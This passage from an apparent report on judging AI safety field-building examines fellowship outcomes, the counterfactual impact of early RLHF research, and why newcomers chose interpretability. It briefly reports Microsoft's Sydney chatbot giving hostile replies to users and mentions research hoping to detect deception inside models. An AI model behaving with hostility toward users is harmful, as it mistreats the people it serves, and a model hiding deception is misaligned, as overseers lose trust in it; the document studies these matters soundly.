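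That exercise predicted who got in, but among those admitted it had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in any of the three cohorts examined. Information from applications as a whole explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, who had all met a high standard, so these figures don't show that MATS selects badly or that what happens in the programme matters more than who enters it. In the winter 2023–24 programme, for instance, 40% of accepted participants had a perfect CodeSignal score, so the test couldn't rank them against each other, but it could still have been good at separating them from applicants who failed. A selection effect depends on how fellows differ from everyone else, which can't be measured from ratings of fellows alone.

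### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams to work on a research project. Arb Research, its outside assessor, tracked 101 participants and estimated that 5 to 10% of camp participants plausibly became AI safety researchers. Other programmes give figures of 70%, 80% or 90%, but the camp is not necessarily worse. Arb was trying to count people who entered the field because of the camp, while the other programmes counted everyone who ended up in it.

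Even this modest estimate is probably too high. The assessors warned that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have moved suddenly into research may not have needed it. The estimate is also uncertain because 5 to 10% of 101 people is only five to ten. If five of the 101 had become researchers, the data would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 2% to 11%.

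Arb's approach is still the best among these programmes because it started with a plausible account of what the camp adds and tried to count only that. The programme that published an unflattering figure was the one with the least money to gain from flattering ones.

ML4Good runs around a dozen courses a year with comparable aims. Each costs about €30,000, mostly for staff, and takes around 20 people from 130 to 150 applicants. That is about €1,500 per participant. At that low cost, a course needs to change only a few careers to be worthwhile, but the alumni survey alone can't show how many it changes.

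### Supply and shortages

Weronika Żurek estimated that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. *Building the field of AI safety* put the whole field at more than a thousand people in 2025. If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed, as MATS reports for alumni who took part before 2025, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join in a single year, more than the entire field had recently contained.

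Some of these people may have already been in the field or completed more than one fellowship. Otherwise, either the field is growing extremely fast or most programmes place a much smaller share of their alumni than MATS does. Żurek leans towards the last explanation. Chris Clay's collection of alumni profiles also suggested a rate of about 80%, but Clay gave several reasons to doubt that figure. Żurek thought the true rate across fellowships was unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

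Her review, written in spring 2026, found that the shortages lay mostly elsewhere.

| Kind of work | Supply | What the field lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 | Senior researchers, research managers, perhaps security specialists |
| Policy and governance | Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships, perhaps several hundred fellows a year | People with both technical and policy knowledge, experienced political operators |
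| Operations and field-building | Few dedicated programmes | Senior operations staff, organisers who know the field well |
| Grantmaking | A few dozen people worldwide | Enough staff for the money available |

Żurek was least certain about policy, where the most comprehensive public source dated from 2023, and some of her evidence on operations came from unpublished interviews. The evidence for the shortage of senior researchers is stronger and includes interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS. He found that organisations had too few experienced people to supervise newcomers, so they had become extremely selective and looked for candidates who could already work independently.

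A training programme that produces good beginners adds to a group that employers already have trouble absorbing, and it uses senior people's time to do so. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% of MATS mentors said that taking on one more participant would slow down their own projects. If a mentor gives up research time to train someone who then can't find a supervisor, the field has used its scarcest resource to produce one that is becoming plentiful. The trade may still be worthwhile if the beginner can soon work alone, or if the training was more valuable than the mentor's research.

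A programme may also train its mentors. MATS mentors in that cohort reported that their mentoring ability had improved by 18% on average, and mentoring experience was among the benefits they named most often. Given the shortages in Żurek's table, if a programme reliably turned competent researchers into good research managers, its placement rate might understate its value. Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Nobody seems to have followed the mentors' later careers to see whether they went on to supervise more people.

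Fellowships are also harder to get into than this supply suggests. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and several take fewer people than they have room for. Programmes that reject promising applicants while places stand empty are apparently protecting their standards or their mentors' time. Żurek fears that the field loses good people this way, since reviewers with thousands of applications can spend only minutes on each. Her suggestions include telling near misses how close they came and referring them to similar programmes. This would help the field but make a later near-miss comparison harder to interpret.

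### Training and selection

According to the published figures, most MATS alumni who answer surveys stay in AI safety, and more than a third of one cohort would have been doing alignment research without the programme. Participants believe they become more skilled, though they cite improvements to their CVs, contacts and references, taken together, more often than gains in skill. AI Safety Camp may have turned a few percent of its participants into researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

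None of this separates the effect of the training from the effect of selection. Suppose two fellowships each report that 80% of their alumni work in AI safety. If 75% of the first fellowship's alumni would have done so anyway, it added 5 percentage points. If only 30% of the second's would have, it added 50. The first fellowship is, if anything, likely to have more impressive alumni, happier mentors and a higher survey response rate, because it chose people who were already committed to the field. Telling the two apart requires information about people who didn't get in.

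MATS is now well placed to compare applicants who received offers with those who narrowly missed them. About 2,200 people applied for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and each mentor's research stream ranked the applicants it considered. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. An evaluator could follow the waiting list and the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers. If the two groups' true success rates were 70% and 50%, the study would have about a 63% chance of detecting the difference, and adding a second cohort of the same size would raise that to about 90%. Outcomes for the summer 2026 applicants, measured eighteen months after the decision, would be available around the end of 2027.

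Two practical difficulties would remain. Some people on the waiting list will have received late offers, so the evaluator should count them by their original rank and use the fuzzy version of the cutoff design. Others will reapply and get in later. MATS's records show that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because they are more likely to get past the early stages. These later admissions would badly contaminate the comparison if the programme promised to be the only route into the field, but if it promises speed, the comparison is close to the right one, because it shows how far ahead the people admitted the first time are of those who had to wait.

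## Testing claims about tools and know-how: the case of RLHF

An evaluator can compare a fellowship's participants with the applicants it turned away, but a code library or a method for managing human judges has no such comparison group. To learn whether one was worth developing, the evaluator has to ask what other people did with it and what they would have used otherwise.

The early research on RLHF is a good case to practise on. People worried about the long-run risks of AI did much of the work, and they justified it partly by the expertise and further methods it would produce. Companies then adopted RLHF on a very large scale, so there is far more to observe than with most alignment projects. Critics also make the serious accusation that the research helped set off a commercial race.

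### Signs that a tool is useful, and ways to fake them

The most convincing sign that a tool is useful is that people who had no part in building it choose it for their own work. An evaluator of the sandwiching team's feedback platform could count the outside groups that have finished a study on it and ask each what it would have used otherwise. Downloads and citations are easier to count but mean much less, because one script can download a library thousands of times and a researcher can cite a tool without running it. The count of outside groups can also mislead. A grantmaker can require its other grantees to use the platform, and a former team member can take it to her new employer, which shows only that she knows how to use it. Checking a year later whether the same groups still use it helps, since people rarely keep using an awkward tool as a favour.

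Time saved on a later task is a more direct test of a speed-up claim, but it is harder to measure. The evaluator would give comparable groups the same study to run, half with the platform and half with whatever they normally use, and count the hours, including time spent learning and repairing the platform. If the platform took 2,000 hours to build, and each outside group spends 50 hours learning it and then saves 150 hours on its first study, the net saving is 100 hours per group, so twenty groups must use it to recover the time spent building it. A team can cheat by choosing a task that suits its platform or by giving the comparison groups a bad alternative. Asking users how much time they saved is even worse, because it leaves out those who gave up on the platform.

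Researchers change jobs often, so it also matters whether a tool remains useful after its developers leave. The test is whether, a year after the last of them has left, somebody else fixes its faults and their successors can start a new kind of study without help from the former lead. A repository that is still online doesn't show this, because storage costs almost nothing, and a team can put off the test indefinitely by keeping one founder as a part-time adviser. Failing the test isn't always a bad sign, since a tool may become obsolete after it has justified the work put into it, or AI systems may take over its job.

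The remaining check is whether a commercial equivalent arrived at about the same time. If a company releases a tool that does the same job in the same month, the project's head start was close to zero, however many people use its version. The evaluator has to decide what counts as the same job, and a defender can describe the tool so narrowly that it has no equivalent, while a critic can count anything vaguely similar. Releasing the tool also changes what other groups build. Some see a good free tool and drop their own, which makes the original look irreplaceable, and others copy it, which makes it look like one of many. The best evidence of what they would have built anyway is therefore a plan or prototype from before the release.

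### Building RLHF, 2017 to 2020

Paul Christiano, who led the summarisation study that Cotra admired, joined OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory. By 2021 he had run its language model alignment team and left for the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In his fullest defence of the work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They therefore took no interest in the deeper problems with the idea, such as what happens when the evaluators can't tell good work from bad. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start on those problems.

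Christiano first considered feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The project went surprisingly well. A language-model prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a good deal of infrastructure for this, because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike succeeded him.

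The work therefore does well on survival. It had three leaders in about three years and continued after each change, so one person can't have held all the know-how.

The result for outside use depends on the date. InstructGPT, the model that came out of Lowe's effort, appeared in early 2022. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher described it as the culmination of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The researcher thought that even people interested only in capabilities should pay attention, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion. By the end of that year, people outside OpenAI were building up their own teams. Interconnects' *Closed-API vs Open-source continues* described a growing commitment to RLHF after ChatGPT. Its writer, who worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, was advertising for interns to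 work on RLHF at scale. The survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* later called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

RLHF has been adopted about as widely as anyone could hope for an alignment method. Companies adopted it because it worked, though, so most of that adoption counts as a direct benefit of the research. The gain in capacity would include the infrastructure for fine-tuning language models and the people who knew how to run such a project.

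There is no measurement of the time saved. Christiano offers no figure, and his own forecasts suggest that it is hard to guess one. He had hoped to finish an RLHF project with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first version of a more ambitious method by the end of that year. He says both forecasts were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

### Christiano's defence as a set of predictions

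Christiano argues that taking ideas from theory to practice builds expertise that will help people implement later alignment proposals, even ones very different from RLHF. He gives as an example a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, although some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. He thinks getting things to work in practice teaches people that they can implement complex things in small steps.

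This defence implies that the people who built RLHF would implement a different alignment method sooner than equally able engineers who had not. The evidence fits this only loosely. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, set up its own RLHF work early, so the know-how evidently moved with the people, but this doesn't show that it helps with a different method. Christiano's team at OpenAI also began work on simple settings in which people needed an AI system's help with parts of a task. That was a step towards a different method, but nobody compared the team's progress with that of engineers who lacked RLHF experience.

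The example about Yudkowsky also implies that people with practical experience will judge better which plans are feasible. Christiano made his forecasts for 2018 before he had much of that experience, so they count for little against him. His later admission is more awkward for the claim. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He surely learned from this, but if we count accurate forecasts as evidence of expertise and inaccurate ones as evidence of learning, no forecast can count against the defence. A fairer test would be to ask people with and without the experience to write down, before an experiment, how large a model a given method will need.

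Christiano also argues that many of the more ambitious proposals need the same technical ingredients as RLHF. He names two that he considers plausible for mildly superhuman systems, debate and recursive reward modelling. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI helpers trained on human feedback to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Both need a way to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is limited, and RLHF provides one.

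The prediction that debate would use the same parts was nearly certain to come true, because its designers built these methods around learning from human judgment, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A riskier prediction is that having the parts early would get debate working early. Christiano reports that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only after that, so the main obstacle was apparently the size of the models. Early work on RLHF may still have shortened the later projects, but by less than the gap between 2017 and the first successful follow-up would suggest.

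He also wrote that researchers can argue about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building the system and studying it. This has turned out partly true. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* lists many difficulties with the method, and nobody could have compiled that list with the same confidence in 2016. But the survey also notes that, despite RLHF's popularity, relatively little public work had set out those difficulties systematically. Companies adopted the method faster than researchers studied its faults. One reason may be that a company whose product behaves well enough has little incentive to pay for a more demanding method. Christiano doubts this kind of explanation, and thinks that without RLHF people would have patched the same faults in cruder ways.

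The benefits of earlier RLHF work don't show that a new RLHF project is worthwhile. Christiano says RLHF research isn't automatically good, and he rejects any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wants new work to address important failures, such as tasks where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right, or models that seem to have information their answers leave out. A funder could use his list to reject many proposals that cite him.

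### Who would have built it

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra guesses that Christiano brought the summarisation study forward by a year or so. That guess covers one paper from 2020, while the 2023 argument under Christiano's post was about RLHF as a whole. The argument took place weeks after ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer application on record, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

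Oliver Habryka, a critic of RLHF research, began the debate by arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that its arrival had not been inevitable. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between the two releases without any other capabilities-focused lab starting its own RLHF work. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI. The gap was closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to late 2022, which strengthens his case.

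Christiano replied that RLHF was always going to happen. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Christiano thought he would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka found this example unconvincing. Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka guessed that he would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

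So the disagreement depends on what one man would have done in response to an argument that nobody made to him. Habryka said he would find it more persuasive to see RLHF teams at organisations that had not been influenced by Christiano's involvement or opinions.

Both Habryka and Christiano could cite Google's conversational model LaMDA, which, according to another commenter, was trained without RLHF as of early 2022. Habryka could say that a rich and capable company with strong reasons to build a chatbot had not adopted the method, while Christiano could say that Google had found another way. Christiano thought a world without RLHF would most likely be one where cruder alternatives worked just as well, not one where nobody had tried.

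It is easier to find out whether the alternatives did work as well. OpenAI trained two closely related models in different ways. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, including its own highest-rated outputs. It trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model, as in RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences. One commenter objected that OpenAI may also have used better data or other improvements for the later model. Another had been unimpressed by the earlier model in small tests of conversation, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

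In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for its hostile replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF determined whether such a product could be sold. Other commenters thought Microsoft had done the supervised tuning badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not. Habryka accepted that this was plausible but offered a bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised tuning and no RLHF, its failures would be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. Of everything in the thread, this bet best met Popper's standard, because it named in advance a result that would count against Habryka.

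One commenter suggested as a compromise that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw modest differences on ordinary tasks while Habryka saw a large one in what a company is willing to release.

Commenters also disagreed about what counts as RLHF, and in particular whether imitating a model's own best-rated outputs is already a form of reinforcement learning. If it is, text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF too, and comparing it with its successor is weak evidence of what would have happened without the method. The broad definition would favor the claim that others built RLHF independently, and the narrow one would favor the claim that the 2017 to 2020 work was essential.

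### Ten billion dollars or a few days

Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT's effect on OpenAI's valuation and the race it started between Google and Microsoft were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first called Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had mattered because people had underestimated language models, and that the release of GPT-4 would soon have corrected this. He argued that crediting $10 billion to every event that could plausibly have had that effect would give a total far larger than the amount to be explained. Habryka then explained his estimate. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion and guessed that it could vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and how well products did. He attributed half of that variation,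 or $50 to $125 billion, to products. His $10 billion was therefore 8% to 20% of what products could explain, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

Seen this way, the disagreement was much smaller. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of $200 to $500 billion, and Christiano said he would probably accept an effect of that size. He also corrected his own objection about the totals. Independent influences add up by their squares, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred influences of $10 billion each (100 × 10² = 100²). Another commenter made a similar point about credit. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each can claim the whole company as their counterfactual impact, so their claims add up to twice the actual impact.

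Both of them then translated the money into time, which Christiano thought was the right unit.

| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Delay to a comparable human-feedback paper without Christiano | Another year or so |
| Christiano | How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | How much later it would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
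| Habryka | How much sooner it arrives because of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly into general AI than most, and so do three to five times as much harm per dollar. He also worried that the number of companies entering the race would make regulation harder. If at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated his own share, including early work on training language models, at a few days, roughly a tenth of that. He called this a wild guess, and also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most in those years, though not among the top ten.

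Research fails Cotra's test for harm if each dollar spent on it draws in about a hundred dollars of other AI investment. Half of Habryka's $10 billion is $5 billion, so on his estimate the RLHF research failed her test unless it cost more than $50 million. A small team could well have cost less than that over four years. Her ratio came from 2021 spending levels, and the calculation doesn't subtract investment that would have happened anyway, so it doesn't establish that the research did harm. But it shows that leverage of a hundred to one, which sounds implausibly high for a typical grant, is possible when one project feeds into a very successful product.

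Christiano thought the strongest case for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF had little to do with it. But RLHF is hard to separate from that work. Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, has since recalled that OpenAI scaled up its models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, some of the harm from scaling should count against RLHF.

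### Credit and blame shrink together

One commenter under Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. Both replies are right, but the commenter's point does limit the defence of the work.

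Let T be the number of months by which the project brought RLHF forward, c the value of each month's head start to people working on safety, and h the harm done by each month's head start for everybody else. Then

net value = T × c − T × h = T × (c − h)

Suppose the head start was 12 months, and each month was worth 3 units to safety and did 2 units of harm. The capacity credit is 36, the harm is 24 and the net value is 12. If others would have built RLHF within a month, the credit falls to 3, the harm to 2 and the net value to 1. A defender who answers the charge of harm by saying that RLHF was inevitable therefore reduces the capacity credit in the same proportion. Likewise, a critic such as Habryka can't hold Christiano responsible for a large acceleration without agreeing that he gave the safety community a large head start.

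Changing T therefore can't change whether the work was good or bad overall, which depends on whether c is larger than h. Habryka remembered defenders of RLHF telling him that it had little commercial importance and that it would probably not happen without them. These claims are compatible, but once the first looks doubtful, the second weakens the defense of the work.

Christiano has a way out, which is to deny that the head start was the same for both groups. "We were doing it before it was a big deal commercially," he wrote, and it would have got done later, when it mattered. If so, safety researchers may have gained three years while companies gained almost nothing, because some other team would have had RLHF ready by the time anyone wanted to sell a chatbot. With separate head starts for the two groups, the net value is

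T(safety) × c − T(companies) × h

and the second term can be close to zero while the first is large.

This defense works only if the extra years were useful to safety researchers, and his account of debate counts against that. He said the argument he found most compelling against the work's impact was that most of the follow-up methods needed bigger models, so safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at a smaller scale. The same reasoning supports leaving RLHF to the people who need it for their products. On this view the expertise was real, but it is unclear what use it had between 2017 and 2022.

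The RLHF team built the infrastructure and trained people who went on to lead other work. Christiano also claimed that early work pushed the industry towards a clean, flexible method that lets developers change what the model is rewarded for, and away from cruder methods without that control. He worried that the alternative was an alignment community that avoids any problem whose solution would be useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. He also thought that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

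Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejected two of these arguments in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, using Christiano's post as an example. The first was that advancing capabilities doesn't matter much if others would do so shortly afterwards, and the second was that people should draw out the abilities of existing systems to avoid later surprises. Conjecture argued that the downsides are much larger than they may appear and that a merely plausible argument isn't a good enough reason to advance capabilities. In the terms of the equation, Conjecture thinks h is large, so even a small T matters. This concern has continued after the dispute over ChatGPT, and Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

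Conjecture's standard seems too strict for most projects, because nearly all useful AI research could help somebody build AI. But it is reasonable for a project whose defenders cite commercial adoption as evidence of success. The more companies use a tool, the better it does on the first check above, and the larger h is likely to be.

### What the record can settle

The dates of the papers and product releases are well established, as are the main movements of staff. They show that the know-how survived several departures and that one line of work ran from Christiano's team to InstructGPT. Internal records could settle much more. If Google or another company had a serious RLHF project under way before InstructGPT appeared, its planning documents would show it, and that is close to the evidence Habryka asked for. Projects that began after ChatGPT can't provide this evidence, because by then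 everyone had seen that the method worked.

An experiment could settle how good the alternatives were. Researchers could take a base model similar to those of 2022, use the same amount of human labour for supervised tuning of one copy and RLHF on another, and have hostile users test both. If the supervised copy were nearly as safe to release, Habryka's estimate of the harm would fall, and so would the credit due to Christiano's team for making RLHF practical.

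Company accounts could show how fast spending on AI rose after ChatGPT, but not how much of that rise GPT-4 would have caused anyway a few months later. People have to estimate that from their general view of how technology develops. Christiano thought he and Habryka continued to disagree because he put more weight on fundamentals and Habryka put more on chance, and no record from 2022 will settle that question. The values of c and h are also matters of judgment, because they depend on how much early practice helps in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

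Schulman could say what he thinks he would have done in 2021 if someone had advised him against working on RLHF. His answer would be useful, but it would have the same weakness as a fellow's guess about how her career would have gone without the fellowship.

Funders can collect better evidence about the tools they are paying for now. Before a team publishes, a funder can ask a few researchers at unconnected companies, in confidence, whether they are working on anything similar and when they expect to finish. If the funder records the answers and the date, someone can later estimate the head start without guessing what a particular engineer would have done.

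## Spotting reasons adopted afterwards: the case of interpretability

Asking a team about its plans before it publishes also produces a dated record of its reasons, which anyone can compare with the reasons the team gives once the results are in. The two may differ even if nobody is being dishonest.

Researchers often pick a project because the problem fascinates them, because their field admires people who work on it, or because it uses a skill they already have. They seldom give these reasons in funding applications. When someone later asks what the project was for, the easiest answer is that it built skills. Staff nearly always learn something, whether or not the experiments work, and people who enjoyed the work remember vividly what it taught them. They may come to believe that they chose the project in order to learn.

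Interpretability is a good field to search for reasons adopted afterwards, because it became popular quickly and some of its researchers have said openly why they chose it. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies models' internal workings in detail, had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

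### Motive and merit

A defence of interpretability research can be true even if the motive behind it is suspect. Someone who took up the field because they like puzzles may have become an excellent engineer, and a practical test would show that. A team may also discover a benefit it hadn't looked for, and can fairly say so.

A team's motive affects how far to trust its claim to have gained skills from the research. If its members would say this whether or not it was true, the claim is almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A blind test of the same skills is just as informative whatever the motive, because the result doesn't depend on what the team would like to believe.

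Researchers' motives also help to predict which areas of a field will attract too many people. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team expects curiosity-driven basic science to attract more researchers than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. The argument is about what the next researcher should do. The team still wants some of the field to do basic science, and concedes that the biggest breakthroughs might come from it.

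The team also responded to the suspicion that it was recommending practical work because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It replied that it has a lot of autonomy, and that people outside AI companies had argued for broadly the same approach. Outsiders can't easily check how much autonomy the team has. The second reply is stronger, because the team credits several of these people with making the points first, and they had no such need. But it shows only that someone could reach the conclusion without that motive, and whether the conclusion is right depends on how well the work goes.

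### Five checks

The following questions help tell whether a team adopted the capacity-building argument after the fact. An outsider can answer most of them from dated documents and a few interviews.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team name the skills or tools before it had results? | A dated plan, job advert or syllabus names them. | They first appear in the final report or in a reply to a critic. |
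| Does the claim about capacity grow as the technical case shrinks? | The claim stays the same size, or grows because of new evidence about skills or tools. | The claim grows, and the only thing that has changed is that the results were bad. |
| Did the team refuse a cheaper way to gain the same skills? | It compared the options and can say what the cheaper one would not teach. | It refused the cheaper one for reasons unrelated to skills, or never looked for one. |
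| Would any result end the work? | The team named one in advance, or has already stopped something because of one. | It treats every result as a reason to continue. |
| Would the team accept the argument from a rival project? | It gives a rival's training value the same weight as its own. | It dismisses the argument when a rival uses it. |

The question about growth is whether the claimed value of the skills has risen in absolute terms, not as a share of the total. Suppose a team expects 70 units of value from its findings and 30 from the skills its staff will gain. If the findings turn out to be worth only 10, skills now account for 75% of the value, and the team can honestly emphasize them in its final report. The report becomes suspicious if the team now values the skills at 60 and nobody has tested the staff since.

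Failing one check is only weak evidence that a team adopted its reasons afterwards, since a small team may never have written them down. Passing all five would make that less likely, but it would not establish that the skills are worth the money.

### Why newcomers chose interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie complained that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability compared with other technical safety work. He gave several signs of this:

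- At the end of the ARENA bootcamp in June 2023, all but two of the 16 final projects were on interpretability.
- Students at the three most recent ML4Good courses all began by being interested in it.
- Apart Research runs hackathons, short events at which teams attempt a research project. Its interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its others.
- The interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and people who tried hard to get in and failed lost motivation.

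Segerie included himself in the criticism. By his account, he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered "how can I recycle that?", and went into interpretability without asking many more questions. He also thought he had steered too many other people towards it.

The figures show that interpretability was popular with beginners, but not why. Participants at ARENA had just spent weeks learning from enthusiasts for the subject, and some may have chosen it because they thought it would reduce risk. The hackathon figure is better evidence that people simply found it appealing, because a short event doesn't commit anyone to a career. Segerie's account of his own motives is the most direct evidence, but it comes from one person. Even if every newcomer had chosen interpretability for fun, it could still have been the most useful thing for them to do. To show that too many people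 were doing it, Segerie needed his separate arguments that other work would reduce risk more.

Segerie's favorite justification for interpretability was itself a capacity-building argument. He found interpretability very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, and compared it to a honeypot. But he thought they would then probably do better to work on something else, unless interpretability was their strong comparative advantage.

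This version can be tested because it includes a prediction about what the recruits do next. Someone could look up the participants behind ARENA's 14 interpretability projects and see how many now work on other safety problems. If most have stayed in interpretability, the honeypot attracted people but failed to move them on to other safety work. Segerie offered no figures on this.

### The ARENA organiser's reply

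The person who had run that round of ARENA objected strongly in the comments, saying that the final projects existed mainly to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group. The original idea had not even been to favour safety projects. According to the organiser, participants gravitated to interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work on it, and because it let them both practise engineering and get a feel for safety research.

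The organiser also cited participants' answers to a question about how their views on AI safety had changed. Some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and some less, but their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more uniformly. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research, and by then had joined Nanda's stream at MATS.

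This defence does fairly well on the checks. The reason was not specific to interpretability, since Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had suggested a similar mix of projects for its own bootcamp. However, the organiser gave this reason in reply to a critic, so the instructions participants received before they chose their projects would be better evidence. There is no sign that skills were used to excuse bad results, because the organiser never claimed that the results of these projects would matter much.

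It is less clear whether another kind of project could have taught the same skills with fewer resources. Almost any group project in machine learning would teach people to write and debug code together. But interpretability projects need little computing power, as Segerie himself pointed out in another exchange, so they may already have been the least resource-intensive option for a bootcamp.

The organiser was also willing to change course and accepted that the latest round might have focused too much on interpretability. Segerie later wrote that he was very happy that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had all diversified their teaching.

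ARENA easily passes the check about rivals. Its organiser is content with final projects unrelated to safety, and so plainly accepts the same argument for other subjects. The defence is consistent, but it supports the bootcamp without giving anyone a reason to prefer an interpretability project to a different one. A funder could accept everything the organiser said and still agree with Segerie that too many people were working on interpretability.

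The organiser's remark about finance is a stronger objection to Segerie's position. His complaint rests on the assumption that people who didn't take up interpretability would do other safety work. One commenter thought many of them would leave the field instead, because interpretability is more fun than, say, governance. If so, interpretability builds the field's capacity even when its findings are worth little. Survey answers about changed opinions can't settle this, but asking participants beforehand what they would otherwise do, as MATS did, would help.

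### Pursuing each goal separately

Segerie objected more generally that people should pursue each of interpretability's many goals separately. For several items on Nanda's list, he answered that interpretability was not the most direct way to achieve the goal. For example, he would work on governance and outreach to get companies to cooperate, and test models' behaviour to set norms for releasing them.

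He is right that a long list of modest benefits can make a weak project look strong, but a project with several benefits can still be the best buy. Suppose a funder values two goals equally and could split its money between two dedicated projects, each achieving half as much as it would with the full budget. A single mixed project with the full budget is better if it achieves more than half as much on each goal as a dedicated project with the full budget would. At 60% on both goals, the mixed project achieves 1.2 times as much in total as the two dedicated projects. At 40%, it achieves 0.8 times as much. Whether interpretability is closer to the 60% case or the 40% case is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for research, recruitment and training.

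Defenders have two better replies than a list. One is to point to a specific benefit that already exists. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text), which led to better designs for another family of models. Readers can check that claim, but Segerie had already used the same example as evidence of harm, because better designs advance capabilities. So even a real and easily verified by-product may not be the kind a safety funder wants.

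The other reply is a plausible account of how the research itself might work. According to *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a critic who says the work is nearly useless in the vast majority of cases is wrong if even one such account has a reasonable chance of being true. The post's example is that deception might be a large-scale pattern inside a model, separate from its fine details, so that researchers could check for it with little effort and without understanding everything else. Its author didn't consider any of these accounts certain, or even more likely than not, and added that they don't make interpretability more important than work on coordination or politics. Such accounts are a good reason to do some interpretability research, whatever anyone's motive for doing it.

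Segerie later graded his post claim by claim. He was still happy to have written it, but he had become more optimistic about interpretability. He thought he had probably been wrong that it would do much to advance capabilities, and said he should have been more charitable about the value of understanding models better. He still thought too large a share of junior researchers had been working on it. He also admitted to teaching interpretability early in his seminar because it catches students' attention, which it does better than his more carefully prepared sessions on risk.

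### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

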